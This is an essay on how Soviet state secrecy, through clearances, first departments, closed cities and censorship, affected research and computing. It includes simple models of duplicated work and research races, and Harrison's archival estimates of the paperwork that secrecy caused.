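# What Secrecy Cost Soviet Science and Computing

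## How the Soviet Union kept its research secret

The Soviet Union kept much of its science and engineering secret, from its own citizens as well as from other countries. It also fell behind the United States in computing, and many people have blamed the secrecy. The question here is whether secrecy reliably slows the side that keeps it, as people who argue against classifying artificial intelligence research often assume.

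All governments keep secrets, but according to the economist Mark Harrison in *Secrecy and the Soviet State*, the Soviet government differed in treating everything as secret unless it authorised disclosure. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* illustrates the scale with figures from the historian R. W. Davies. Between 1930 and 1941 the central government and its main economic committee published 3,990 decrees, and Western scholars supposed that these were a high proportion of the total. When the archives opened, scholars learned that the total was 32,415.

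### The four pillars

Harrison describes four pillars of Soviet secrecy, one of which was the state's monopoly of nearly everything. In 1914 the state owned about 8 per cent of the Russian Empire's productive assets. By 1937, according to official figures, the socialist sector produced 99 per cent of output, though Harrison thinks this somewhat exaggerated. The state therefore owned a scientist's employer, publisher and telephone exchange, and it could close private channels of communication. In the early 1950s Vladimir Fridkin, an engineer at the Institute of Crystallography, designed a Soviet photocopier, and colleagues began asking him to copy articles from foreign journals. When the security police noticed, they had the machine taken apart.

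The Soviet government also censored publications and broadcasts. It founded its censorship agency, Glavlit, in June 1922, and from about 1930 censors checked almost everything before it was printed or broadcast on the radio. A Soviet science journalist who defected in 1966 put Glavlit's staff at 70,000 or more. This is one outsider's estimate, but even if it is much too high, Glavlit was far larger than the tsarist censorship, which employed 46 censors in 1917. Glavlit worked from lists of forbidden topics. According to *The materiality of secrets*, by the historian Asif Siddiqi (2023), these lists grew from a few pages in the 1930s to 183 pages in 1987. The lists were also secret, and people who could not consult them tended to assume that more was forbidden than really was.

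The third pillar was a code of conduct that the ruling Communist Party had kept from its years as an underground movement. Its central rule was need-to-know. On 5 May 1927, the Politburo, the party's top committee, resolved that officials should disclose secret matters "only to those for whom it is absolutely necessary to be informed." To support this rule, the code required a named person to be responsible for every secret document at each stage of its life, and barred anyone from the secret correspondence until they had been vetted. Need-to-know leads to compartmentalization, the division of secret work so that each person or institute knows only the part that superiors judge necessary.

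The last pillar was the security police, who became the KGB in 1954 after several changes of name, and their offices in the workplace. Harrison recounts in *Secrecy*, drawing on Jonathan Bone's work, that in 1927, after a scandal over carelessly handled papers, the police codified what counted as secret and at what level. The production plans of military factories became top secret, and the location of a single defence factory became secret. The procedure for handling secret documents was also classified, so outsiders could not discuss the rules, let alone contest them.

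### Lists, clearances and first departments

A general list of state secrets, and the more detailed lists that each ministry derived from it, determined which research was secret. Evgenia Lezina (2020), in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, compared versions of the general list and found that it grew from 12 sections in 1926 to 146 in 1980. The government published the list up to 1956, but from 1959 the list itself was secret. A separate manual, the Instruction, told institutions how to handle secret papers and people. It grew from 27 pages in 1929 to 222 in 1987.

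The Soviet Union classified documents and projects as "secret", "top secret" or "of special importance". To see them, a person needed a clearance (*dopusk*), the KGB's permission to see secrets up to a given level. Form 3 gave access to secret material, form 2 to top-secret material, and form 1 to material of special importance. In 1965 the government added form 4, which did not need the KGB's approval.

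An applicant for one of the higher clearances submitted an autobiography, a questionnaire and a list of close relatives, and the KGB checked the names against its files. From 1972 the grounds for refusal included keeping in touch with relatives in capitalist countries, having once emigrated, or a conclusion by state security that access was "undesirable". The rules forbade anyone to tell applicants that the KGB had turned them down, so managers had to make up another reason. A laboratory could lose the best person for a job because he wrote to an aunt abroad, but in Lithuania about 600 of the 12,000 people with form 1 or form 2 clearance held it despite compromising facts in their files. By the mid-1980s the KGB was running up to 2.5 million such checks a year across the country.

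Even with a clearance, an employee could get secret papers only from the first department, the office that registered, copied, stored and issued them. Every Soviet agency and enterprise had one, including bakeries, sewing factories, universities and rocket institutes. Until 1965 it was usually called the "secret department". Lezina found that KGB officers did not usually head or staff these offices, though many Soviet workers believed they did. However, the KGB had a say in appointing their chiefs and often recruited informers there.

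The government's March 1948 version of the Instruction set the pattern for the following decades. Siddiqi shows that much of it concerned physical security. Secret departments needed strong doors, reliable locks, and iron bars, shutters or curtains on the windows. Typists worked on secret texts in a separate room, and at the end of the day they had to hand in even spoiled sheets and the backing paper from the typewriter roller. All this took time, and Harrison calls the effort officials spent on it a secrecy tax.

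### Who did the research

In *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (1982), Arthur Alexander of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the organisation of Soviet research for a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. He had no access to Soviet archives and warned that knowledge of the military side was incomplete, but the outline is clear enough.

The Academy of Sciences was the leading center of fundamental research. It had about 200 institutes, and its largely independent Siberian Division had about 50 more. Universities and technical colleges also did research, mostly on contract and in small, scattered projects. But the industrial ministries, the government departments that ran the economy branch by branch, did most of the work. They carried out more than 90 per cent of the country's applied research and development and, depending on the year, between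 8 and 23 per cent of its basic research.

Nine of these ministries produced weapons or their components, and the work of building a computer was divided among several of them. The Ministry of Radio Industry made computers and guidance equipment, the Ministry of Electronics Industry made integrated circuits, and the Ministry of Communications Equipment Industry made telephone and radio gear. Alexander reports a saying among Russians that dealings between two ministries were harder than negotiations between hostile countries. Each ministry was also divided into research institutes, design bureaus, which developed products, and factories, which built them. Each type had its own administration and incentives.

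The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) was a government body above the nine weapons ministries, which had seats on it alongside the Ministry of Defence and the state planners. When a lead design organisation wanted to start a project, it drafted a decree naming the participants, their tasks, the money and the timetable. Once the VPK approved the decree, it bound all the participants, whatever ministry they belonged to. This process let organisations in different ministries work together, but it required the VPK's approval and served only projects that somebody had already proposed.

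The Soviet defence complex was very large. *The Factories, Research and Design Establishments of the Soviet Defence Industry* (Dexter and Rodionov, 2026) now has 34,116 entries. These include factories, civilian plants that could switch to military work, and some establishments listed more than once under successive names, so the total is not a count of secret laboratories. It still gives an idea of how many separate compartments information might have to cross.

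### Closed cities and post-boxes

Some of this work took place in closed cities, settlements with restricted entry that the state built around secret research or production and often left off maps. Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, traces them to the atomic bomb project of the 1940s and argues that their isolation and the evasive language used about them came from the Gulag, Stalin's system of labour camps. A decree of March 1954 gave several, including Ozersk and Seversk, the legal status of towns. Their public names combined the name of a larger city with a number. The photographer Sergey Novikov (2016), in *ZATO*, notes that the authorities told residents of Krasnoyarsk-26 to say they lived in Krasnoyarsk.

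The "post-box" institute, which outsiders knew only by a postal number, was far more ordinary and could stand on a normal street in a normal city. Post-box G-4602, for example, was the Ministry of Radio Industry's Scientific Research Institute of Electrography in Vilnius, the capital of Soviet Lithuania. According to figures Lezina found for 1986, 511 of its 2,175 employees had form 3 clearance, 180 had form 2, and 11 had form 1. The other two thirds had no KGB-approved clearance.

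### The path of one result

Suppose an engineer at an institute much like that one finds a better way to correct errors in a computer's memory in 1973. The engineer and the discovery are invented, but the rules are the real ones Lezina and Siddiqi describe, and some of the figures come from G-4602.

The result is first checked against the ministry's list of secrets. If the memory is for a missile guidance computer, the work is probably already classified, and the new method becomes classified too, even if it would work just as well in a payroll machine. It is likely to remain classified. In January 1977, KGB head Yuri Andropov complained in an order that institutions did not routinely review the secrecy of their documents, so the volume of protected material kept growing.

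The engineer's report goes to the closed typing room and then to the first department. From this point, the rules protect the physical document more than the information in it. In 1954 an engineer at NII-88, a rocket institute near Moscow, lost two copies of a report on testing a missile guidance system. A commission established that the report, though stamped secret, contained nothing secret. The institute kept searching for the copies anyway and extended the search to at least three other institutes, Siddiqi writes, but never found them.

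A colleague down the corridor who is struggling with the same memory errors may read the report only if he has the right clearance and a recognised need. At an institute with G-4602's figures, at most 191 of 2,175 people are eligible to read a report stamped "top secret". He might still hear about the method over lunch. Everyone with access to secrets had signed a pledge not to disclose them, but the rules don't show how well people kept it among friends.

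A researcher at another institute of the same ministry had to know that a report existed before he could ask for it. Institutes did exchange secret letters, and their libraries had closed sections with secret bulletins and reports, but these channels carried information to people whom somebody had already thought of as recipients. An open journal also reaches people whose interest nobody has foreseen, and the secret channels were much worse at that.

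A separate ministry, the Ministry of Electronics Industry, makes the memory chips. A VPK decision could order the two ministries to cooperate on the guidance computer, and they would then probably share the method as part of the project. Otherwise, the engineer's superiors have little reason to share it. An Academy institute might learn of the method through a military contract or through a member who sits on an advisory panel. Alexander found that both became increasingly common from the 1960s on. A university lecturer with no such contract or panel seat would have to wait for an article, which had to pass a review for secrets before any journal could print it.

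Informal contact was also limited. According to Harrison, most long-distance telephone calls still went through an operator in 1971, and the average Soviet citizen made fewer than two long-distance calls in 1970, compared with 35 in the United States. Poverty and poor equipment explain part of that gap, but Harrison argues that the authorities also held back direct dialling so that the KGB could keep up with monitoring calls.

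None of these barriers was absolute, and people could get past most of them legally. But doing so required one person to ask, another to approve, and both to know beforehand that the knowledge was worth the effort.

### Three kinds of restriction

Three different restrictions ran through the same offices, and they are easy to confuse.

The familiar kind of secrecy, towards foreigners, aims to stop other states from learning what a country can do. From 1948 the Instruction barred everyone with access to secrets from contact with foreigners outside official duties. From 1972 the head of an institute had to clear any visit by foreigners with the local state security office at least five days ahead, and keep an approved list of staff who could meet the visitors.

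Departmental secrecy meant that one Soviet ministry or agency withheld information from another, whether for security or for advantage. In August 1948 the Finance Ministry, which was drawing up the national budget, asked the Interior Ministry to confirm how many prisoners and guards the labour camps held. The Interior Ministry refused, saying that too many people in the Finance Ministry and the banks would see the figures, and proposed to provide only financial summaries from then on, as the armed forces already did. The officials may have been sincere about security, but it would also have suited them to have no outsider checking their numbers. It is unclear from the documents, which Harrison found in the archives, which motive counted for more. Research managers had the same two reasons to refuse whenever another ministry wanted to look at their work.

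Ideological censorship was meant to select information fit for the public and to shape the right attitude towards the Soviet and Western systems, according to KGB Documents' *Ideological censorship*, a page from an online archive of KGB papers. It could apply to material that was not secret. Libraries moved the works of Leon Trotsky and other disgraced revolutionaries into closed stacks, although the books had been in print for years. It could also hinder scientists. When copying machines reached Soviet offices in the late 1970s, first departments wrapped and sealed them over public holidays, for fear that someone would sneak in and copy anti-Soviet leaflets.

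In practice the same people enforced all three. Glavlit's original 1922 list put military secrets next to anti-Soviet propaganda and pornography. Lezina reports that in 1986 the KGB in Ukraine, which had a directorate guarding industrial secrets, opened 10 preliminary files on suspected espionage and 285 on anti-Soviet agitation.

Soviet secrecy rules could keep information from Soviet engineers even when foreigners already had it. In the summer of 1969, a group of Soviet engineers visited a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and wrote a report of about 350 pages on their return. They did not know that a recent order had made every report on a foreign trip secret. Their first department told them to copy the whole report out by hand so that the closed typing room could retype it. It relented only under pressure from the head of the enterprise, and accepted a stamp on the back of each page instead.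 Foreigners had built the machines and displayed them publicly, so the stamp could hide from them, at most, what had interested the Soviet visitors, but it kept the report's contents from other Soviet engineers. A government that classifies a field of research chooses to keep it secret from foreigners. This may also produce departmental secrecy, but it does not require ideological censorship, so harm caused by that censorship is weak evidence about classification.

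### From Stalin's last years to glasnost

The rules were harshest in the last years of Stalin, who died in 1953. In 1947, after some potentially valuable Soviet medical research had reached the West without permission, the government widened the definition of state secrets, gave discoveries and inventions their own section, and set heavy penalties even for careless disclosure. According to Harrison, ministers objected that thousands of officials now had to enforce a law they lacked the clearance to read.

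Some information became public again during the thaw, the relaxation that followed Stalin's death. In February 1956 Anastas Mikoyan, one of Stalin's former deputies, complained to a party congress that economic statistics were still locked in the chief statistician's safes, and a statistical yearbook began to appear again that year. Libraries returned thousands of books to the open shelves. Much less changed for researchers in the weapons ministries. The defence industry stayed top secret until the end of the Soviet Union, and the secrecy system around it kept growing. The Instruction more than doubled in length between 1959 and 1965. Siddiqi (2021) argues that the line between open and secret knowledge kept shifting and that the authorities kept issuing new edicts to fix it. This is a reason for caution with undated testimony about the Soviet system.

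In a KGB order of January 1977, Andropov stated that unnecessary restrictions on the exchange of information were damaging the country's scientific and technical progress. The admission carries some weight because the KGB ran the secrecy system and had little to gain from criticising it. But the order gives no examples of affected projects and no estimate of the damage, and its practical purpose was to get the lists of secrets updated. The new general list took until December 1980 and was the longest yet.

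Glasnost, the policy of openness that Mikhail Gorbachev introduced in the second half of the 1980s, made open criticism of secrecy possible. In 1988 a KGB colonel, Vladimir Rubanov, used the Communist Party's own journal to attack the "cult of secrecy". The rules changed more slowly. The Instruction of 1987 was the longest of all and gave the KGB more power over the ministries, though early in 1988 the KGB stopped most of its vetting for form 3, the lowest clearance, because it had judged the vetting useless. An internal review the next month concluded that more than 70 per cent of specialists with the two higher clearances never came into contact with a state secret. In August 1990 a committee of the Soviet parliament heard that unjustified secrecy was costing the country 30 to 40 billion rubles a year, about as much as the state spent on education and health. Lezina does not give the calculation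 behind this figure, which covers the whole economy, with no separate estimate for research.

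## Theory: how secrecy could slow research or help it

Secrecy can harm research in several largely unrelated ways, and it can also help. Anyone who puts a single figure on its cost, as the parliamentary committee did, has to decide which losses to count and which gains to subtract.

### How secrecy can slow research

Suppose an institute spends a year testing an alloy for computer memories and finds that it fails when warm. The report goes into the first department. The next spring an institute in another ministry, unaware of the tests, starts on the same alloy and also loses a year. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modelled a similar problem between two competing firms with two lines of research. Each firm benefits when its rival works in the wrong direction, so neither reveals its dead ends, and each repeats the other's failed work. The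 firms also give up risky projects early. The model has no government or classification, so ordinary rivalry produces some repeated work by itself, and only repetition beyond that can be attributed to state secrecy.

Poor management can also cause duplicated work. Harrison, in *The Market for Inventions*, quotes the director of a Soviet rocket institute, who complained in May 1942 that one department had 26 research topics for 10 engineers and that work was often "done many times". He blamed his institute, not secrecy, because it took on topics outside its experience instead of passing them to organisations that knew the subject.

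Errors can also last longer in a secret project. Imagine a missile laboratory that uses a wrong figure for how fast its computer's circuits heat up. Only six people are cleared to read the calculation, and they all learned the figure from the same handbook. A university specialist would quickly spot the mistake, but she has no clearance. The historian Peter Galison argues in *Removing Knowledge* (2004) that the United States spent billions of dollars on secret projects that could not have survived open international review, including an atomic aeroplane and an X-ray laser. This is plausible, but the failure of a secret project doesn't prove that open review would have stopped it. The Soviet Union ran about ten projects in the 1930s to power aircraft with steam turbines, and all of them failed. Engineers in Germany, France, Britain and the United States tried the same thing, and at least one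 of the American projects was described openly in print.

Secrecy may keep a method developed in one field from people who need it in another. An oil geologist might have a way to pick faint echoes out of noise that a radar engineer in a post-box institute needs, but neither reads the other's reports. Galison mentions American radio astronomers who discovered that the intelligence agencies had long known important things about the astronomers' own best instruments. He also notes that secret satellites built to detect Soviet nuclear tests led to the discovery of gamma-ray bursts, now a major subject in astrophysics. In that case secrecy's effect was mixed, since the secret programme launched the satellites. Missed exchanges between fields are the hardest losses to find in an archive because they leave no records.

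Secrecy also slows the ordinary business around research. If an engineer orders a transformer but isn't allowed to tell the factory what it will power, staff there have to guess, and the transformer may have to go back. Besides this secrecy tax, fear could also slow Soviet officials. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison 2017) describes how this happened in the labour camps after the secrecy law of 1947. The existence of each camp was a state secret, yet no commandant could order food, receive a rail delivery or collect a payment through the bank without revealing it. Commandants wrote anxious letters to their superiors, who set up working groups, but years went by without a solution. Business slowed but didn't stop, and eventually people found ways round the problem and the fear faded. This evidence comes from camps, but laboratories also need suppliers and bank accounts, so they could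 have faced similar delays.

People sometimes classify information to protect themselves. Harrison found that Soviet weapons designers in the 1930s used secrecy to fend off both customers and competitors. Managers kept their production costs secret from the defence ministry, although the law set the price of weapons at cost plus a fixed margin. A laboratory whose prototype has failed can likewise use secrecy to withhold the test results.

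*The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* (Harrison 2003) describes how this worked among the designers of steam turbines for aircraft. An engineer named Vinblad was supposed to help with a turbine at the Kirov factory in Leningrad, but nobody would issue him a pass, and he apparently stayed outside for a year. A colleague explained that each designer wanted the turbine to carry his own name. Designers also had a financial reason to keep their results secret, because a rival who obtained them could apply for funds without having paid for the experiments, and his project would then look like better value. Mikhail Kaganovich, who ran the aircraft industry, told the designers, "In our country there are no secrets."

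Vetting may also keep out good people. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin predict that a dictator will test the loyalty of able candidates more severely, because they are more dangerous rivals. Harrison gives figures from KGB lists drawn up in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys in 1972. Ten people whom the KGB had refused clearance averaged 14.2 years of education, compared with 12.5 years for 79 people who held senior posts despite compromising facts in their files. Ten people are far too few to settle the question, and all ten still had their jobs.

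### When duplication is a waste

Assigning several teams to one problem can be sensible. Suppose three teams each have a 30 per cent chance of solving it, and their approaches are independent, so one team's failure does not make another's more likely. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 per cent. The second team adds 21 percentage points to the first team's 30, and the third adds about 15.

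If the three teams unknowingly try the same approach, which will work for all of them or for none, the chance of success stays at 30 per cent but the cost triples. At a million rubles per attempt, each success costs on average about 4.6 million rubles with independent approaches and 10 million with identical ones.

Real cases mostly fall in between, because a team can also fail through its own mistakes. If an approach has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and a team using a sound approach gets it to work 60 per cent of the time, one team has a 30 per cent chance of success. With three teams using the same approach, the chance that at least one of them will succeed is about 47 per cent, so repeating the work helps, though much less than trying different approaches would.

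Openness can reduce variety in research, because researchers who have all read the same exciting article may take up the same approach, while isolated teams may happen on different ones. Harrison counts roughly 30 major Soviet projects for new kinds of aircraft engine between 1932 and 1946, of which 7 concerned rockets, 10 steam turbines and 13 jets. Other engineers wanted to improve the piston engine instead and thought all of these people were dreamers. The officials paying for the work could not tell who was right, so it made sense for them to spread the money across different approaches.

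Some of the overlap was also deliberate. Harrison explains that the Soviet government gave rival aircraft bureaus similar specifications to make them compete. Civilian institutes working on related problems, by contrast, might not have known about each other. It is therefore hard to tell from a list of parallel projects alone which overlap was deliberate.

### What secrecy can gain

The most obvious gain from secrecy is that rivals learn less. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear scientists stopped publishing their work on fission. The kind of reactor they were planning needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split atoms more effectively. Galison credits this halt in publication with leaving German scientists to struggle throughout the war with heavy water as their moderator, when graphite was far more useful. He does not examine what the Germans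 would have done with the unpublished articles, so the size of the effect is uncertain. American officials who decide whether to classify something have to weigh the "net national advantage", which Galison notes can consist of lead time.

A protected team may also get more money and materials. The Soviet supply system favored secure facilities, which could obtain things that others could not. According to Harrison, other enterprises cultivated links with them for this reason, and asked for higher clearances so that their managers could visit. The laboratory gains from this, but for the country it is partly a transfer, because copper that goes to a missile institute does not go to a university. The country gains only if the missile institute makes better use of the copper.

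Secrecy can help a team keep its focus, since outsiders who do not know about a project cannot lobby to change it. It may also protect research from politics. In one anecdote, Abram Ioffe, who directed a physics institute in Leningrad in the 1930s, wanted to support research on the atom when the authorities were demanding practical results. He gave a group of young physicists a laboratory and put a "Stockroom" sign on the door, and the party inspectors walked past it. But Ioffe was hiding the work from the state, and the state's own secrecy gave researchers much less protection. In the Great Terror of 1937–38, the police arrested the director of the main rocket institute and several of its designers, including Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet missile and space programme.

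### Harrison's trade-off

Harrison's secrecy/capacity trade-off relates secrecy to state capacity, which is roughly a government's ability to take decisions and have its officials carry them out. Harrison argues that when secrecy is very low, increasing it raises capacity because secrecy "keeps out opportunists and troublemakers". Beyond some point the harm outweighs this benefit, and capacity falls as secrecy grows. Harrison places the Soviet Union well beyond that point.

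In his 2023 review of Harrison's book, the economist Anders Åslund accepted the falling part of the curve but doubted the rising part. The Nordic countries have practised extreme public transparency since the 18th century, and Åslund credits them with the greatest state capacity in the world. His objection is fair, but Nordic governments also keep military secrets, so their example doesn't show what would happen without any secrecy. The Soviet case depends on the falling part of the curve.

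A ruler may choose heavy secrecy even though it reduces the state's capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under little secrecy the state has a capacity of 100 and the ruler has a 70 per cent chance of still being in power in ten years. Heavy secrecy cuts the capacity to 80 but raises the chance to 95 per cent. A ruler who cares only about the capacity he can expect to control in ten years compares 70 (100 × 0.7) with 76 (80 × 0.95) and chooses secrecy. Harrison describes the same trade-off, in which Soviet leaders gave up a good deal of capacity to secure their hold on power. The trade-off was better for them at some times than at others. *Why Secrets?* (Harrison, 2003) describes conditions under which Stalin's officials gained by hiding economic information, including tempting opportunities for their subordinates to trade privately, fragile trust among those subordinates, and secrecy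 that took few resources to maintain.

Harrison also argues that if the costs of secrecy were large, the rulers must have expected benefits at least as large. But this only follows if the rulers could see the costs, and his own research gives reason to doubt that they could. Soviet leaders had concealed military spending so thoroughly that by the 1980s none of them knew the true total. Leaders who could not find out what they spent on defence are unlikely to have had a good idea of what secrecy was costing their laboratories.

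*The myth of Leviathan* (Fomin 2024), a critical reply to Harrison, attributes Soviet secrecy to the country's long military mobilisation and compares it with secrecy in other states at war. Under either explanation, Soviet rulers had reasons other than research to keep the system, so the fact that it lasted seven decades is poor evidence that it was good for research.

### Absolute and relative slowing

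A country can slow its own research through secrecy and still gain on a rival. Its research slows in absolute terms if it makes less progress than it would have made working openly, and in relative terms if it loses ground to a rival.

Suppose countries A and B are racing to build the same machine. If both publish their research, A needs 60 months and B needs 72, so A leads by 12 months. If A classifies its work, B can no longer use A's results and needs 80 months. Secrecy also slows A's own researchers, and the length of that delay determines whether A's lead grows or shrinks.

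| A's loss of speed | A finishes after | B finishes after | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (open research) | 60 months | 72 months | 12 months |
| 10% | 66.7 months | 80 months | 13.3 months |
| 11.8% | 68 months | 80 months | 12 months |
| 20% | 75 months | 80 months | 5 months |
| 25% | 80 months | 80 months | None |

If A loses 10 per cent of its speed, it finishes almost seven months later than it would have in the open, but its lead still grows. If it loses 20 per cent, the lead shrinks to 5 months. A keeps its 12-month lead if it finishes after 68 months. It takes 60 ÷ (1 − s) months, where s is the share of speed it loses, so the break-even loss is s = 1 − 60/68, or about 12 per cent.

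In general, secrecy helps A in the race if it delays A by fewer months than it delays B. If A needs T months in the open and secrecy delays B by d months, secrecy helps A as long as it reduces A's speed by less than d ÷ (T + d). Here T is 60 and d is 8, so the limit is 8 ÷ 68, or about 12%.

The delay to the rival therefore matters a great deal, but it may be small. B may have spies, or may never have relied on A's results. B may also respond by trying harder. Harrison found that when foreign journals stopped reporting on new aircraft engines, Soviet designers told their superiors that other powers were advancing in secret, and asked for more money. If extra money let B finish in 76 months instead of 80, A's break-even would drop from about 12 per cent to about 6.

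The side that is behind usually has less to gain from secrecy, because it has fewer results that its rival wants. If B classifies its work and this delays A by one month, B falls further behind if secrecy slows its own research by more than 1 ÷ 73, or about 1.4 per cent. In computing, the Soviet Union was in B's position. Departmental secrecy makes the trade-off worse, because it slows a country's own engineers and does little to hinder foreign ones beyond making spying harder.

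### What would count as evidence

To show that secrecy slowed research in absolute terms, one has to compare secret research with the same research done in the open, but that open research never took place. The closest substitutes are to compare two fields in one country that differ in secrecy but are similar in funding, people and difficulty, or to compare one field before and after the rules changed. Counts of paperwork measure effort, but they do not show whether researchers or clerks did the work, or whether it delayed any machine's completion.

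Duplication is good evidence of a loss if the teams did not know about each other, used the same approach and could have done more useful work instead. It also matters who reported it. Harrison shows that Soviet research managers regularly complained of "parallelism" when they were trying to take over each other's projects, so a complaint in the archives may be better evidence of ambition than of waste. In December 1937, for example, the head of one steam-turbine bureau complained that six projects were scattered across four institutes and three cities, and proposed to bring them all together in Moscow. When the ministry wanted to concentrate the work at an institute in Leningrad a few months later, he protested.

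Showing relative slowing requires evidence about both countries, including how much the rival depended on the other side's results, what its engineers read, copied or stole, and how much longer they would have taken without them. The physicist Edward Teller's case for openness was largely about keeping ahead of the Soviet Union, and so about relative slowing. The gap between Soviet and American computers cannot establish either kind of slowing by itself, because a country can also fall behind through poverty or because its rival speeds up. A lead can also hide slowing. Someone who knew only that A finished after 66.7 months and B after 80 could not tell that secrecy had delayed A by more than half a year.

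## Archival counts: the paperwork cost of secrecy

Soviet officials recorded every step in handling secret papers, so this work left extensive archival records, unlike the exchanges between scientists that never happened. Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, used these records to estimate the size of what he calls the secrecy tax, the working time officials spent whenever a secret document changed hands. A personal instruction might change hands once or twice, but a decree that Moscow sent to every district could do so hundreds of times. Unlike an ordinary tax, the secrecy tax raised no revenue, because all of that time went into handling the documents.

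### The life of a secret document

On 7 February 1965 Juozas Petkevičius, deputy chief of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania, signed a six-page report to Moscow on how people had reacted to Nikita Khrushchev's fall from power. A note on the back of the last page recorded that a typist called Kuzina had made two copies the day before, that copy 1 went to Moscow and copy 2 to file 236, and that someone called Baltinas was responsible for the document.

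The sender of a secret paper logged it in a ledger of outgoing items, and the recipient logged it in a ledger of incoming ones. A ledger was typically a bound volume of 200 pages, in which officials recorded by hand the dates when each paper was copied, received, returned and destroyed. The secretariat of the Gulag, the labour-camp administration, acquired 343 ledgers of incoming correspondence in two years from 1951, with nearly 70,000 pages in total.

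If a packet arrived with a page missing, the recipient called in colleagues and wrote a sworn statement with them to avoid blame. Some enquiries went on for years. In 1944 Stalin's war cabinet sent a secret telegram to a factory manager who was away, and the town's party secretary took charge of it. Five years later someone asked where it was. The party secretary said he had handed it over without getting a receipt, and the manager swore he had never received it. After two more years the investigators still could not say who was at fault.

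Important offices counted their secret papers on the first of every month, and at least two people had to sign the count. In the Gulag's security administration, a senior veterinary officer called Kuzkin signed the count for April 1951, which came to 805 incoming and 167 outgoing documents. The next year he signed two certificates for burned files. His case proves little about engineers, but it shows that secrecy paperwork could take up specialists' time.

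Whenever someone new took over an office, the staff made another full inventory. In June 1965 two senior lieutenants of the Lithuanian KGB signed a six-page inventory when one replaced the other as head of a first department. The office held 1,400 pages of documents in files and 2,600 pages of ledgers recording what had come in and gone out.

Each secret document was eventually archived or burned. Two or more officers signed a certificate for each batch they burned, and one certificate from August 1952 had a 32-page appendix listing every item. Some certificates were false. In 1949, after Stalin had turned against the head of the state planning agency, 33 documents that had been certified as burned turned up at the home of an official from the agency's secret department.

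### Why officials had to count the counts

In the Soviet system, the existence of a secret document was secret, as well as its contents. A ledger of secret documents showed that they existed, so the ledger was secret too, and officials had to include it in the next inventory, which was also secret, and so on. When the Supreme Court sent the KGB its list of secrets for approval in December 1956, the KGB returned it with a new entry: "All correspondence on questions of secret file management".

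Each additional secret document therefore created more work than handling that document alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every four secret pages need one page of records. If the records are not secret, 1,000 pages of documents need 250 pages of records. If the records are secret, those 250 pages need about 63 more, which need about 16 more, and the total approaches 333 pages of records. Harrison could not measure this multiplier because the archive's catalogue does not separate records of documents from records of records. American officials avoided it from the 1950s to 1982, when presidential orders barred them from classifying a reference to a secret document unless the reference revealed the secret.

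In April 1974, KGB officers in Lithuania reported that 1.3 million secret and top-secret items had passed in and out of their offices in the previous year, about 1,000 per employee and over 4 per cent more than in 1972. They urged unit heads to write less. Harrison found no sign that this had any effect.

### A third of the files

The Hoover Institution, an American research centre, holds microfilms of the Lithuanian KGB's archive and a digital catalogue that describes each file. Harrison excluded the case files on individuals and sorted the remaining 3,433 management files by keywords in their descriptions. He first took out the files on armed resistance to Soviet rule, then those on the handling of secrets, and assigned the rest to subjects such as police work and foreigners.

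| Share of files opened | 1940–1953 | 1954–1982 | 1983–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed resistance | 76% | 8% | 2% |
| Handling of secrets | 8% | 34% | 71% |
| Police work | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| Matters relating to foreigners | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Number of files | 1,992 | 1,003 | 438 |

Harrison's main result is that handling secrets produced 34 per cent of the surviving files from 1954–1982, the peacetime decades between Stalin's death and Brezhnev's. This was more than any other activity he could identify, including police work, the KGB's main purpose.

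The 71 per cent for the last period is probably high because of which files happened to survive. The archive has about two ledgers of incoming and outgoing papers from a normal year, but 249 from 1984 and 1985. Officials kept ledgers for a fixed term, such as ten years, and then apparently burned them. The KGB left Lithuania before the term for these ledgers ended. Without the 249 ledgers, about 62 of the remaining 189 files concern secrets, or 33 per cent, almost the same as before.

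The ledgers of 1984 and 1985 also suggest that the KGB had filled and burned similar numbers of ledgers in earlier years. Harrison concludes that 34 per cent may be too low. But the figure could also be biased upward, because certificates of burning are meant to outlast the papers they list. Most of the surviving files on secrets from 1954–1982 are inventories, certificates and similar records, so the archive may have kept proof of destruction but lost the ordinary work. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

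### Is a third a lot?

Harrison offers two comparisons. London's Metropolitan Police spent about 5 per cent of its £3.2 billion budget on routine paperwork and checking in the mid-2000s, which was enough to make headlines. In 2010 the US departments of Defense, State and Justice spent $5.7 billion on protecting classified information, or 3.1 per cent of the $184.6 billion the government spent on military personnel, foreign affairs and legal work.

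Harrison admits that neither figure closely matches his own. The London figure has nothing to do with secrets, and the largest item in the American figure is computer security, which the Lithuanian KGB did not need in the 1960s. Both are also shares of money, while his is a share of files.

The biggest problem is that the two totals cover different things. The American total includes the pay of soldiers and sailors who rarely handle secret documents, whereas Harrison compared the KGB's secret-handling files only with its other management files. If paperwork hypothetically took up a fifth of KGB officers' time, and a third of that paperwork dealt with secrecy, then secrecy would take up about 7 per cent of their time. That is roughly twice the American share, but Harrison's comparison makes the KGB share look more than ten times as large. As Harrison suggests, counting office files from a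 Western agency of the same period would be a much better test.

Measured by the share of people with security clearances, the United States looks more burdened by secrecy than the Soviet Union. About 1.5 per cent of Americans had a clearance in 2011, compared with Harrison's rough estimate of 0.8 per cent of people in Soviet Lithuania in 1979.

### From a secret police office to a laboratory

The Lithuanian KGB had about 1,200 employees in a republic of three million people, so its paperwork cost the state next to nothing. The one-third figure matters only if other organisations had similar burdens. *Costing secrecy* (Harrison 2015) ranks the assumptions this would require. Harrison thinks it fairly safe to assume that the Lithuanian KGB resembled the KGB elsewhere, and that the archive did not keep a disproportionate number of files about secrets. It is a strong assumption that the KGB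 was no more secretive than other Soviet organisations, although they all had first departments and followed the same procedures. He calls it completely speculative to assume that all activities produced the same amount of paper per unit of effort. Harrison ultimately applies the one-third figure only to the core agencies of government.

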